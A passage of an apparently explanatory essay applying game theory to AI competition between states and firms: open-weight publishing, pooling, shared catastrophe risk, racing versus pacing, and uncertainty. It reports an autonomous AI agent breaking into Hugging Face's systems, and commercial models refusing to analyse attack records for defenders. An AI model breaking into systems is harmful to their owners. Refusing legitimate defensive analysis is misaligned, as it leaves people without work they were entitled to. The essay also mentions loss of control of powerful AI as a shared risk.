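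The hedge depends on Chinese firms continuing to publish and on American policy. In July 2026, companies including Microsoft and Nvidia objected after reports that the United States might restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep their own copies of the weights, along with the capacity to run them.

A follower can change the leader's payoffs by specialising, which Chatham House describes as becoming indispensable in one segment of the supply chain. If the leader would lose vital supplies by withdrawing access, that loss makes its offer of access believable, as the penalty does in the technology game. For example, Europe, Japan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines, memory chips and materials that the American industry depends on.

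Winter-Levy's article argues that such leverage is useful in almost every plausible future, and most useful where AI threatens middle powers most. Brookings warns against treating these positions as a way to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. The threat also has to be credible, and it fails Selten's test if the state would not carry it out. Companies that stopped selling to the United States would lose important customers, so their governments might back down. American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that other countries build with American technology, so those countries do not fully control their leverage.

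A follower's best strategy depends on how fast AI is improving and on what Winter-Levy's article calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best AI and open or cheap alternatives. The premium limits what the leader can charge, because a follower will not pay more than the extra value the best model offers over a free one. If the premium is small, hedging gives a follower most of what it needs. If the premium is large and progress is fast, the United States has the most reason to restrict access and a free model is a poor substitute, so a position in the supply chain is worth much more to a follower.

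### Why pooling invites free-riding

Europe, Japan and South Korea together have capital, industrial data and large markets. Brookings proposes that they pool what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing infrastructure, while each keeps control over how it uses the results. The effort would focus on industrial AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other critical systems, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price.

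Each member would still prefer the others to pay. Suppose four countries can each put 4 into a joint project, and every unit contributed is worth 0.4 to each of them. If they all contribute 4, each gets back 6.4, a gain of 2.4. A country that keeps its money while the other three pay gains 4.8. Since a country gets back only 0.4 of each unit it puts in, it always does better by keeping its money, so no country contributes and all four miss out on the gain of 2.4.

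Brookings proposes giving access only to countries that contribute. A country that keeps its money then gets 0 instead of 4.8, so contributing is its best reply if the other three contribute. But the project may still fail to start. A country that pays alone loses 2.4, two that pay together lose 0.8 each, and contributors gain only when at least three pay, so if each country expects the others to stay out, all of them do. Binding purchase orders from governments can help, because they visibly commit the first members. Brookings points to Airbus, which had its own balance sheet and firm launch orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association but little capital, and no single party was responsible for a product. It never produced a competitor to the big American providers.

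If the project excludes non-members, it loses customers that would help it reach an efficient size. But selling to them gives countries that paid nothing a second supplier, and American and Chinese firms then have to offer better terms to those countries as well as to members.

Cost is another obstacle. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years. The European Union's tender for large AI computing centres, opened in July 2026, offers up to €10 billion of public money, while five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Government purchasing is a more promising source of support, since public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year. Even a successful project would still be subject to American export controls, at least at first, because Noetra, the Japanese industrial AI venture that Brookings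 suggests building on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

### Withholding what a rival gives away

A leader can also publish its model's weights, which gives every follower the technology without conditions. If a rival has already published a comparable model, it is less clear what a state gains by keeping its own weights private.

In Commey's model, withholding a model's weights delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. With the paper's illustrative numbers, a sophisticated adversary takes about 1.05 years on average to obtain a substitute, for example through theft or a foreign release. Ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, take about 1.43 years. After a year, the adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute, compared with 50% for the defenders. Publishing the weights would raise both chances to 100%, which is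 a larger increase for the defenders.

Now suppose the adversary already has a rival's open model that is just as good for its purposes. Withholding no longer deprives it of anything. Commey shows that publishing, with safeguards that casual users are unlikely to remove, is then better if

D + B − M > ρ·I

Here D is the yearly harm that better-equipped defenders prevent, B is the yearly benefit to other users, and M is the yearly harm from extra misuse by amateurs. I is the one-off loss from being unable to recall the weights, which the discount rate ρ converts into a yearly amount. The condition has no term for the rival state, so only misuse by amateurs or rare disasters can justify withholding the weights.

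D may be small, because defenders can use the rival's model too. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack records because the records contained real attack code, so the company's staff ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines. A government that barred its hospitals and power companies from using Chinese models would slow its own defenders but not its adversaries.

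Withholding still protects abilities that the rival's model lacks. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. An adversary that needs the better model has to steal it, get around its safeguards or wait for the next open release. At the pace of 2026, that wait would probably last months.

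Publishing a model can also reduce what followers will pay for a rival's. Suppose access to an American model is worth 7 to a middle power and going alone is worth 4. The middle power would then pay up to 3 for access. If a free Chinese model raises the value of going alone to 6, the middle power will pay at most 1. China earns no fee from the free model but reduces the most the United States can charge by two thirds. American chip controls may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but as Commey notes, they cannot stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

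Commey points out that withholding a model protects a laboratory's subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer, so a laboratory may want to withhold more than is good for society. A company may also publish too much, since publishing can undercut a competitor while other people bear the harm from misuse.

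## Adding a risk of catastrophe that all states share

In the games so far, one state's investment could leave another with less money, fewer customers or weaker security. Advanced AI might also cause a disaster that harms every state, whoever caused it. For example, a faulty warning system could start a war, or people could lose control of a powerful AI. The leader and the follower then each benefit from the other's restraint and are endangered by the other's recklessness.

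The investment game can include a shared risk of catastrophe if each state loses h for every unit that either state invests. The table uses h = 3 and keeps the rivalry parameter g at 1/2.

| | Investments | Total | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous** | 6, 6 | 12 | 0, 0 |
| **One state leads** | 12, 3 | 15 | 9, −31.5 |
| **Joint planning** | 3, 3 | 6 | 9, 9 |

When the states choose simultaneously, each counts only the harm to itself, so they invest twice as much as they would if they planned together. Having a leader makes the danger worse. The leader still invests 12, as it did without the danger. The danger gives the leader a reason to invest less, but it also makes the follower invest less, which makes the leader's investment more profitable. The follower would also offset half of any cut the leader made. With these numbers, the effects cancel exactly.

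If g is −1/2, the follower responds to the leader's restraint by holding back too, instead of undoing it. So the leader does best to hold back when the danger is large enough, as in the earlier example of cyber spending.

### When a laggard gambles

Danger also depends on how carefully a state uses what it has. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states racing to use a risky technology for strategic advantage. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and every period has three steps:

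1. Both states see both knowledge levels.
2. They choose simultaneously whether to deploy the technology and, if so, how powerful a version, up to their own level.
3. A deployment wins the race, causes a disaster or fails harmlessly. If nobody has won or caused a disaster, the race continues, and each state may move up a level.

Deploying a more powerful version makes a state more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state takes less risk if it deploys a version one level below its knowledge, because it understands that version better. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can win without risk. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, but both states get −1 if there is a disaster. Stafford and colleagues call e the enmity between the states. It lies between 0 and 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing.

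Suppose the frontrunner is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the laggard's version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it is used. If the laggard caught up before deploying, it could use an equally powerful version with a 1% risk. Let p be the chance that a version of this power ends the race in a given period, by victory or disaster.

If two tied states both wait, each has an even chance of losing, which gives an expected payoff of −e/2. Deploying the safer version removes that chance of losing with probability p but adds a 1% risk of disaster, so it is worthwhile if p·e/2 is above 0.01. If p is 0.14, e must be above about 0.14. A laggard that is almost sure to lose has more to gain from deploying, but it faces the 11% risk. It deploys if p·e is above roughly 0.11, which at the same p requires e above about 0.8.

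| Enmity, e | Laggard | Tied states | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | Waits | Wait | Neither |
| 0.14 to 0.8 | Waits | Deploy the safer version | A tie |
| Above 0.8 | Gambles | Deploy the safer version | A gap |

A weaker laggard gambles only if its enmity is higher. If p is 0.12, for example, e has to be above about 0.9. A laggard therefore gambles only if it is both strong and very hostile. When it does, the frontrunner may also take more risk, hoping to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

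Helping a strong and very hostile laggard catch up can therefore lower the shared risk, and so can helping the frontrunner get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. But helping the laggard raises the risk when enmity is moderate, and nobody has measured e for the United States and China. Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity may be the better policy, and in their model doing so never makes the race more dangerous. These results all describe the least dangerous equilibrium, and real states might end up in a worse one.

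### Safer technology and bolder use

Making a technology safer can lead states to use it more boldly, which is called risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues show that the bolder use can outweigh the improvement. The table shows their example, in which enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. The safer version's risk of disaster stays at 5%, and only the risk of each state's most powerful version changes.

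| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Both wait, but deploy the safer version if they become tied | 4% |
| 18% | The frontrunner deploys the safer version and the laggard waits; if tied, both deploy the most powerful | 9% |
| 16% | Both always deploy their most powerful version | 17% |
| 6% | Both always deploy their most powerful version | 6% |

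Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% more than quadruples the chance of disaster. Once both states always deploy their most powerful version, they cannot become any bolder, so further cuts do make disaster less likely. But even when the risk is cut to 6%, disaster remains more likely than it was when the risk was 21%.

When enmity is higher, states are already willing to use riskier technology, so safety research is more likely to reduce the danger. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results with a rival power until the results are good enough to reduce the risk substantially. Researchers could also work on the less powerful version, to give states a better reason to choose it.

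The effect is milder when rivals adjust their speed gradually. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories that race through a period of rapid progress with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from an illustrative scenario. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept the same pace, the chance would fall to 63%. But the laboratories respond by raising the share of their computing power used to make models more capable from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. For the larger safety improvements that Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26 to 34% of the gain, so safety research is still worth doing in this model.

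### Pacing development to match safety

In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two rival firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. (This g is unrelated to the g in the investment game.) Whenever the frontrunner is above the threshold, a disaster can strike that permanently ends both firms' profits. The rate at which disaster strikes, called the hazard, may rise with the frontrunner's distance above the threshold. If the frontrunner pauses, the danger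 lasts until the threshold catches up.

A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on its position:

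- The laggard races until it catches up.
- The frontrunner races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or the laggard catches up. The distance can be zero, in which case it moves along the threshold at speed g.
- Tied firms race up to the threshold and then move along it together. If they are already above it, they pause if the distance is small and race if it is large.

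The result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as costly as it is under the actual hazard, which may change during the race.

| Effective hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cut-offs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20% and g is 1/2. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both pace, their profits grow by 5% a year and there is no danger. Joint pacing therefore beats joint racing once the effective hazard exceeds 5% a year.

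At that point pacing becomes an equilibrium, but racing remains one too. A firm that slows down loses 15 points of growth from its own progress, and gets 10 back only if its rival also slows down. So if each firm expects the other to race regardless, both keep racing until the hazard exceeds 15% a year. Between 5% and 15% they are in a stag hunt, in which both prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a frontrunner that paces until a determined rival catches up does about 1.5% worse than if it had raced from the start.

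When the hazard is below 5%, both firms are better off racing, so they have no reason to agree to slow down. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a government that also counted its citizens' lives would want to slow down at a lower hazard.

Stronger rivalry keeps racing an equilibrium at higher hazard levels. If α is 100% and β is 90%, joint progress still raises profits by 10% a year, and pacing still becomes an equilibrium when the hazard reaches 5%. But racing now remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches 50%. Faster safety progress lowers both cut-offs. With the original α and β, raising g from 1/2 to 0.8 lowers the cut-off for pacing to 2% and the cut-off for racing to 6%.

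The firms also won't pause if safety is too far behind. Suppose α and β are at their original values, g is 1/2, the hazard is 10% a year above the threshold, and the firms discount future profits at 15% a year. Two tied firms that follow the pacing strategy will pause if safety needs up to about 3.2 years to catch up with them. If it needs longer, they race forever, even though pacing is an equilibrium strategy.

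Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, pacing would require the United States to let China catch up before the two slowed down together. With a gap of months, this would not take long, but the United States would have to give up its lead and then rely on China to slow down. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), rules that slow development in one country alone can raise the global risk by letting the follower catch up. The two governments would also need to agree on the safety threshold, which the model assumes everyone knows.

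### Hidden capabilities

AI companies often have unreleased AI systems. In an extension of the model, a firm's progress becomes visible, brings in profits and creates danger only when the firm deploys the result, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races can therefore build a lead before its rival responds.

If the effective hazard is below the lower cut-off, pacing cannot last, however short the lag. If it is above the upper cut-off, pacing can last, however long the lag. Between the two cut-offs, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. The table shows the longest lag at which pacing can last if the hazard is constant above the threshold, g is 1/2 and the discount rate is 15%.

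| Hazard per year | α and β | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 30%, 20% | 1.0 years |
| 10% | 30%, 20% | 5.8 years |
| 10% | 100%, 90% | 1.0 years |

Strong rivalry makes secrecy more damaging because a hidden lead is worth more. An independent evaluator working inside a company and reporting on its unreleased models would shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest the research organisation METR as an example. Better information makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

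Whether firms can see each other stop is just as important in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which assumes that stopping is permanent and that danger comes only from developing the technology further. The firm that stops first is then a leader. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past the point where more progress would not be worth the danger even if its rival stood still, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there can also be an equilibrium in which they race forever and disaster eventually becomes certain.

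### Why fear of ruin may fail to stop a race

Greater danger favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it may not do so in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people do.

In Tan's model, the first of two states to deploy AGI takes nearly the whole prize. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, π the probability that the AGI is safe, and S the share of the prize that goes to the other state. If the AGI is unsafe, both states lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

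- first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- other state: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares going first with coming second. In the table, V is 50, I is 10, π is 0.8 and S is 0.

| Loss from ruin, D | First to deploy | Other state | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 200 | −10 | −40 | 30 |
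| 2,000 | −370 | −400 | 30 |

When D is 200, a state prefers to go first if V is above 12.5, but deployment is worth its risks to that state only if V is above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". The region grows as D rises because the upper threshold rises and the lower one does not change. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive, because a state that waits can expect peace to continue.

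Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each state thinks it would be more careful than its rival. Suppose a state believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. This belief adds 0.1 × D to the advantage of going first, which is 20 when D is 200 and 200 when D is 2,000.

But the comparison leaves out the case where neither state deploys. If both wait, each gets 0, or more if safety research makes a later deployment worthwhile. When D is 200, this is better than the −10 from going first, so a state that expects its rival to wait should wait too. The size of D is irrelevant only to a state that is convinced its rival will deploy if it doesn't. Tan makes this assumption openly, since the model describes a race already under way where the rival accelerates by default. The model explains why such a race is hard to leave, but it does not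 show that two states that could still agree to wait would start one.

Tan's finding that competitors may race at an expected loss also appears in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), where firms race if the market is large enough, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The most important difference is whether a state can reduce the danger by holding back. In Tan's comparison, a state can't do this because its rival deploys an equally risky system anyway. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so a frontrunner can reduce it by slowing down, at least until the laggard catches up. A laggard's restraint does not directly affect the hazard.

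The models also differ in what happens to the state or firm that comes second. In Tan's model, the second state gets almost nothing and cannot respond, because the first deployment ends the game. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the firm that falls behind still earns a profit and can catch up later, and each firm can punish the other for racing by racing in return.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind *The Selfish Moratorium*, includes cases in which both states pause even though the winner would take everything, because they consider a catastrophe severe enough. In the paper's model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing puts safety first, so a state's choice changes the risk. At some intermediate levels of perceived severity, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

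Roussel and colleagues also find that racing is most likely when the two states are nearly level, whereas Stafford and colleagues find that a very hostile laggard can be more dangerous while it is behind. The findings probably differ because catching up gives the laggard a safer way to compete in Stafford and colleagues' model, while racing is equally risky at every gap in Roussel and colleagues' model. Whether a smaller gap between the United States and China would make AI safer therefore depends partly on whether China would use its new knowledge to reduce risk or only to go faster.

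Gan separates two reasons why laboratories rush. They compete for a prize, and each counts only its share of the danger it adds. Removing the competition first closes about 91% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between a race and a common rule on research. Removing it after the laboratories already count all the danger they add closes only 39% of the gap, so the two causes reinforce each other. These figures are weak evidence of how much competition really matters, because Gan chose its strength to make the laboratories race at an assumed speed.

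If the contest matters a great deal, sharing the prize should help. In Tan's example with D at 200, promising 44% of the prize to the state that comes second would be enough to stop either state deploying AGI before it was worthwhile for the two together. An offer to share technology could therefore reduce the danger by making second place less frightening. But the winner would have to keep this promise after it had won, when the other state would have little power to enforce it. Tan also considers a deposit that a state forfeits if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate, but the deposit would have to be twice the loss that ruin causes each state, which no state could afford.

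## Adding uncertainty

In most of the games so far, each state knows what AI will be worth, what the other state has done and what that state wants. Real governments have to guess all three. Uncertainty can make either cooperation or conflict more likely, depending on what the states are unsure about.

### Committing early or waiting to learn

A leader in the investment game gains by choosing how much to invest before the follower does. But it may have to do so before anyone knows a, the return on each unit invested. Suppose a is equally likely to be 12 + σ or 12 − σ, so its mean is 12 and its standard deviation is σ. As before, g is 1/2.

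If one state commits early, it still does best to invest 12. The follower waits, learns a, and invests a − 6. The leader's average payoff is 36, however large σ is. If both states wait until they know a and then invest simultaneously, each invests a/1.5 and gets a²/4.5. Since a² averages 144 + σ², each state gets 32 + σ²/4.5 on average. Committing early is therefore better only if σ² is below 18 (σ below about 4.2).

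| σ | Value of a | Leader's payoff if it commits early | Each state's payoff if both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 15 | 54 | 50 |
| 3 | Average | 36 | 34 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 17 | 66 | 64.2 |
| 5 | Average | 36 | 37.6 |

A state that waits can invest a lot if the return turns out to be high and a little if it is low, but a state that has already committed to 12 can't change its investment. *Pre-commitment and flexibility* (Spencer and Brander, 1992) studies this trade-off for competing firms.

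The follower gains even more from uncertainty, because it learns the value of a before it invests and the leader doesn't. Its average payoff is 18 + σ²/2, which reaches the leader's 36 when σ is 6.

This changes which states would agree to lead. If both commit early, each invests 8 and gets 32 on average. Under Hamilton and Slutsky's early-or-late rules, both states act early if σ is below 4.2, and both wait if σ is above about 5.3. Between those values, each state does best by matching the other's timing, so both might act early even though they would get more by waiting. No leader emerges at any of these levels of uncertainty, so a model needs some difference between the states to produce one.

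Suppose the laggard's average return is 11 instead of 12, and good or bad news changes both states' returns by the same amount. The laggard now gains from committing first only if σ is below about 3.5, while the frontrunner's cut-off rises to about 4.6. When σ is between these values, only the frontrunner gains from committing first, so it is the more natural leader.

The calculation assumes that a state that waits learns the exact value of a. If waiting removed only half the variance, committing would remain better until σ reached 6. Nobody has measured σ for national AI programmes, and the better choice probably differs between parts of a programme. For example, a government could secure land and electricity early but wait to see what AI is worth before buying most of the chips.

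### When the follower cannot see the move clearly

The leader also needs the follower to know what it has done. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in the follower's observation eliminates the first mover's advantage.

Suppose both states expect the leader to invest 12, and the follower's intelligence service reports the leader's investment correctly 99% of the time. If the service reports 8, the follower concludes that the report is mistaken, because it is certain the leader invested 12, and it invests 6 as planned. It would do the same after any other report. But if the follower will invest 6 regardless, the leader's best reply is to invest 9, not 12. The follower can work this out, so the two states cannot both expect 12.

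The same reasoning rules out every definite amount except 8, where each state's investment is its best reply to the other's. The states therefore invest what they would have if they had moved simultaneously, even though the report is almost always right.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this result depends on ignoring mixed strategies. They showed that Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium, which is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

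The technology game has a similar equilibrium. Suppose the follower receives a report on whether the leader has offered or withheld its technology, and the report is wrong 10% of the time. In the mixed equilibrium:

- The leader offers with probability 0.9.
- The follower always joins after a report of an offer.
- After a report that the leader has withheld, the follower joins with probability 0.375.

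A report of withholding is now equally likely to be true or false, because the leader withholds and the report is right in 9% of cases (0.1 × 0.9), and the leader offers and the report is wrong in another 9% (0.9 × 0.1). After such a report, joining and going alone are both worth 2 to the follower on average, so it is willing to choose at random. The leader gets 2.875 whether it offers or withholds, so it is willing to randomise too. If the report is wrong only 1% of the time, the leader gets 2.99, almost the 3 it gets when the follower sees its choice perfectly.

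The commitment survives because the leader sometimes withholds. Since a report of withholding might be true, the follower takes it seriously, and this deters the leader from withholding more often. However, the outcome where the leader withholds and the follower ignores every report is still an equilibrium. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players choose between equilibria selects the one close to Stackelberg. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends part of the reply to more players. In almost all games, small noise leaves at least one of the original subgame-perfect outcomes nearly unchanged.

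*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested the two predictions on students in Berlin, who played for money in a small version of von Stackelberg's market. Each leader chose between the Stackelberg quantity and the quantity from simultaneous play. The follower then received a report of this choice, and numbered chips drawn from an urn determined whether the report was correct. Players met a new opponent in each round.

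| Chance of a wrong report | Leaders choosing the Stackelberg quantity, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, five rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1%, five rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

With experience, most leaders learned to commit despite the noise. Followers mostly treated the report as the truth. In the noisy games, when the report showed the Stackelberg quantity, they went against it in only 16 of 212 cases. (Huck and Müller suspect that some leaders in the game without noise got bored and tried something else.)

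This is encouraging for a leader whose rival sees its investments imperfectly, but states do not get ten practice rounds against different opponents. The first round may be the closest parallel to a decision that governments make once, and with 10% noise, most leaders did not commit in that round.

A follower may also have to pay to observe the leader's move. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including the Stackelberg market, even a small observation cost removes the value of commitment. A follower that is sure what the leader has done will not pay to check, so the leader, expecting no check, has no reason to keep to that move. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational.

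The technology game is an exception even with rational players. If checking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the follower checks half the time and otherwise joins without checking. The leader then offers with probability 0.9 and gets 3, the same as when checking didn't lower the follower's payoff. So the follower doesn't have to check every time, only often enough to make withholding risky for the leader.

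Bagwell's follower ignores reports because it is certain what the leader will do. Governments rarely have that certainty. If the follower does not know the leader's costs, for example, it cannot predict exactly how much the leader will invest, so it can learn something useful from a report. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) re-examines Bagwell's result for leaders with such private information. Still, a leader that relies on commitment has good reason to make its move easy to see.

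### Whether India believes the offer

In the China–India game, India may see a Chinese offer clearly but not know whether China will honour it. As before, India joins only if it thinks the chance of getting the technology is at least 1/2.

Evidence can move India across this threshold. Suppose India can study how China treats other partners, and this gives the right answer about China's intentions 80% of the time, whether or not China intends to honour the offer. If India initially sees a 30% chance that China will honour it, a favourable finding raises this to about 63%, and India joins. If India starts at 15%, the same finding raises the chance to only 41%, and India still goes alone.

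With evidence of this quality, the finding affects India's decision only if India's initial estimate is between 20% and 80%. Regardless of the finding, India refuses if its estimate is below that range and joins if it is above. China would gain little from a modest gesture of good faith towards a government whose estimate is outside the range. To change that government's decision, China would need to offer stronger evidence, such as a penalty or technology delivered in advance.

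### When India might refuse any offer

China may also be unsure about India. Suppose that with probability t India would accept an offer it trusted, and that otherwise it would refuse any offer, perhaps because it does not want to depend on foreign technology. China moves first and cannot withdraw its offer. If China withholds, India goes alone either way and China gets 7. If China offers, it gets 6 when India joins and 10 when India refuses, for an average of 10 − 4t. China therefore makes an offer if t is below 3/4.

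So China offers its technology when India is fairly likely to refuse it, and withholds it when India is almost sure to accept. This strange prediction comes from the payoff of 10 that Wu assigns to a refused offer. The next table shows what happens if the payoffs from a refused offer and from cooperation change.

| Value of a refused offer to China | Value of cooperation to China | When China makes an offer |
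|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | If t is below 3/4 |
| 8 | 6 | If t is below 1/2 |
| 7 | 6 | Never |
| 10 | 7.5 | Always |
| 6.5 | 7.5 | If t is above 1/2 |

In the last row, China finds a refusal mildly embarrassing and values cooperation more than withholding. It then makes an offer only if India is likely to accept, as most people would expect a government to do. The leader in the technology game follows the same rule because it gets 3 from an accepted offer, 2 from withholding and 1 from a refused offer.

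The difference affects what India should do. Suppose India would accept an offer, but China puts the chance of this at 80%. With Wu's payoffs, China withholds and India gets 4. If India appeared slightly more reluctant and China's estimate fell to 70%, China would make an offer and India would get 5. So India should talk about self-reliance even if it wants to cooperate. With the payoffs in the last row, the same talk could lose India an offer. The value of a refused offer needs better support than a general appeal to China's image before anyone bases advice on this game.

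### Whether openness about capabilities makes a race safer

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study whether a dangerous race is safer when the two states know how far ahead or behind they are. They find that it depends on how much a small lead matters.

In their model, each of two states has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each state then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows the state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus s. The winner uses the technology, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If there is a disaster, both states get 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the states, as in the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe.

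A state whose performance is better by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m·d))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 1, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning. This rises to 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations:

- **Unknown:** neither state knows either capability, including its own.
- **Private:** each state knows only its own capability.
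- **Public:** both states know both capabilities.

The limiting case, in which the better performer always wins, is simple enough to solve by hand. When capabilities are public, the laggard can try to win by cutting its safety. Winning would then be worth its own safety level to it, and losing is worth (1 − e) times the frontrunner's. It stops cutting when the two are equal. The frontrunner, meanwhile, keeps as much safety as it can without losing its lead, so its safety exceeds the laggard's by exactly the gap in capability. Together these conditions give

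frontrunner's safety = gap / e

up to a maximum of 1. If e is 0.9, a gap of 0.9 lets the frontrunner be completely safe. A gap of 0.45 leads to a 50% chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 to a 90% chance.

When capabilities are private, a state cannot base its safety on the capability gap. Its safety is instead its own capability divided by 1 + e, again with a maximum of 1. A weak state chooses less safety because it fears its rival is stronger, while a strong state can choose more.

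Openness is therefore dangerous when the states' capabilities are close. Secrecy is dangerous when the winner is weak, which in this limiting case happens only if both states are weak. Both being weak is rarer than the two being close. If μ is 3, for example, the two capabilities are within 0.3 of each other 19% of the time, but both are below 0.3 only 1% of the time. The next table uses the model's formulas for the limiting case with e at 0.9.

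| Range of capabilities | Chance of disaster if unknown | If private | If public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0 to 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

States are safest when they know nothing about either side's capabilities, because neither can discover that it is weak and needs to take risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this is never more dangerous than private information. But it probably doesn't describe AI, because a government usually knows roughly what its own country's laboratories can do.

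Openness looks better when luck plays a larger part in the race. In simulations with μ at 1.44 and e at 0.9, private information is more dangerous than public information when m is below about 6, and less dangerous when m is above that. When m is low, two states that know they are evenly matched have little to gain from cutting safety, so both become more careful. Under private information, weak states respond less to the lower stakes, and they sometimes win by luck with an unsafe version of the technology.

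The loser can add to the danger if it also runs risky tests. In the unknown case with μ at 1.44, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 56% if both states' safety matters equally. A state that acts more cautiously bears all of the resulting loss in performance, but much of the benefit goes to a rival.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War races. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet production. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Better information might have prevented this part of the race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, however, intensified competition by revealing that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in satellites. The United States, which launched its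 own four months later, made its programme a priority. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals.

These cases fit the claim that information can either start or prevent a race. They are weaker evidence about safety, because producing more missiles or launching a satellite sooner does not show that a country became more careless.

Decisiveness may also rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the Americans and the British were much more certain that a bomb was feasible, and the United States greatly increased its spending. If so, openness would be safest early in a race and could become dangerous near the end.

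The United States and China are only months apart in AI, and public tests make much of this visible. The model implies that this combination is dangerous if the race is highly decisive. But the race's decisiveness, m, depends on whether a lead of a few months would bring a lasting advantage, which is one of the main disputes about AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about imminent human-level AI could itself increase the risk, since states that believe the race is decisive cut more corners. AI has advanced quickly since then, so such a belief has become harder to dismiss as hype.

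The model also assumes that states choose their safety levels once and cannot make agreements. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can respond to each other over time, hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slowdown. Openness about capabilities could therefore help states that are trying to stop racing, even if it harms states that are bound to race.

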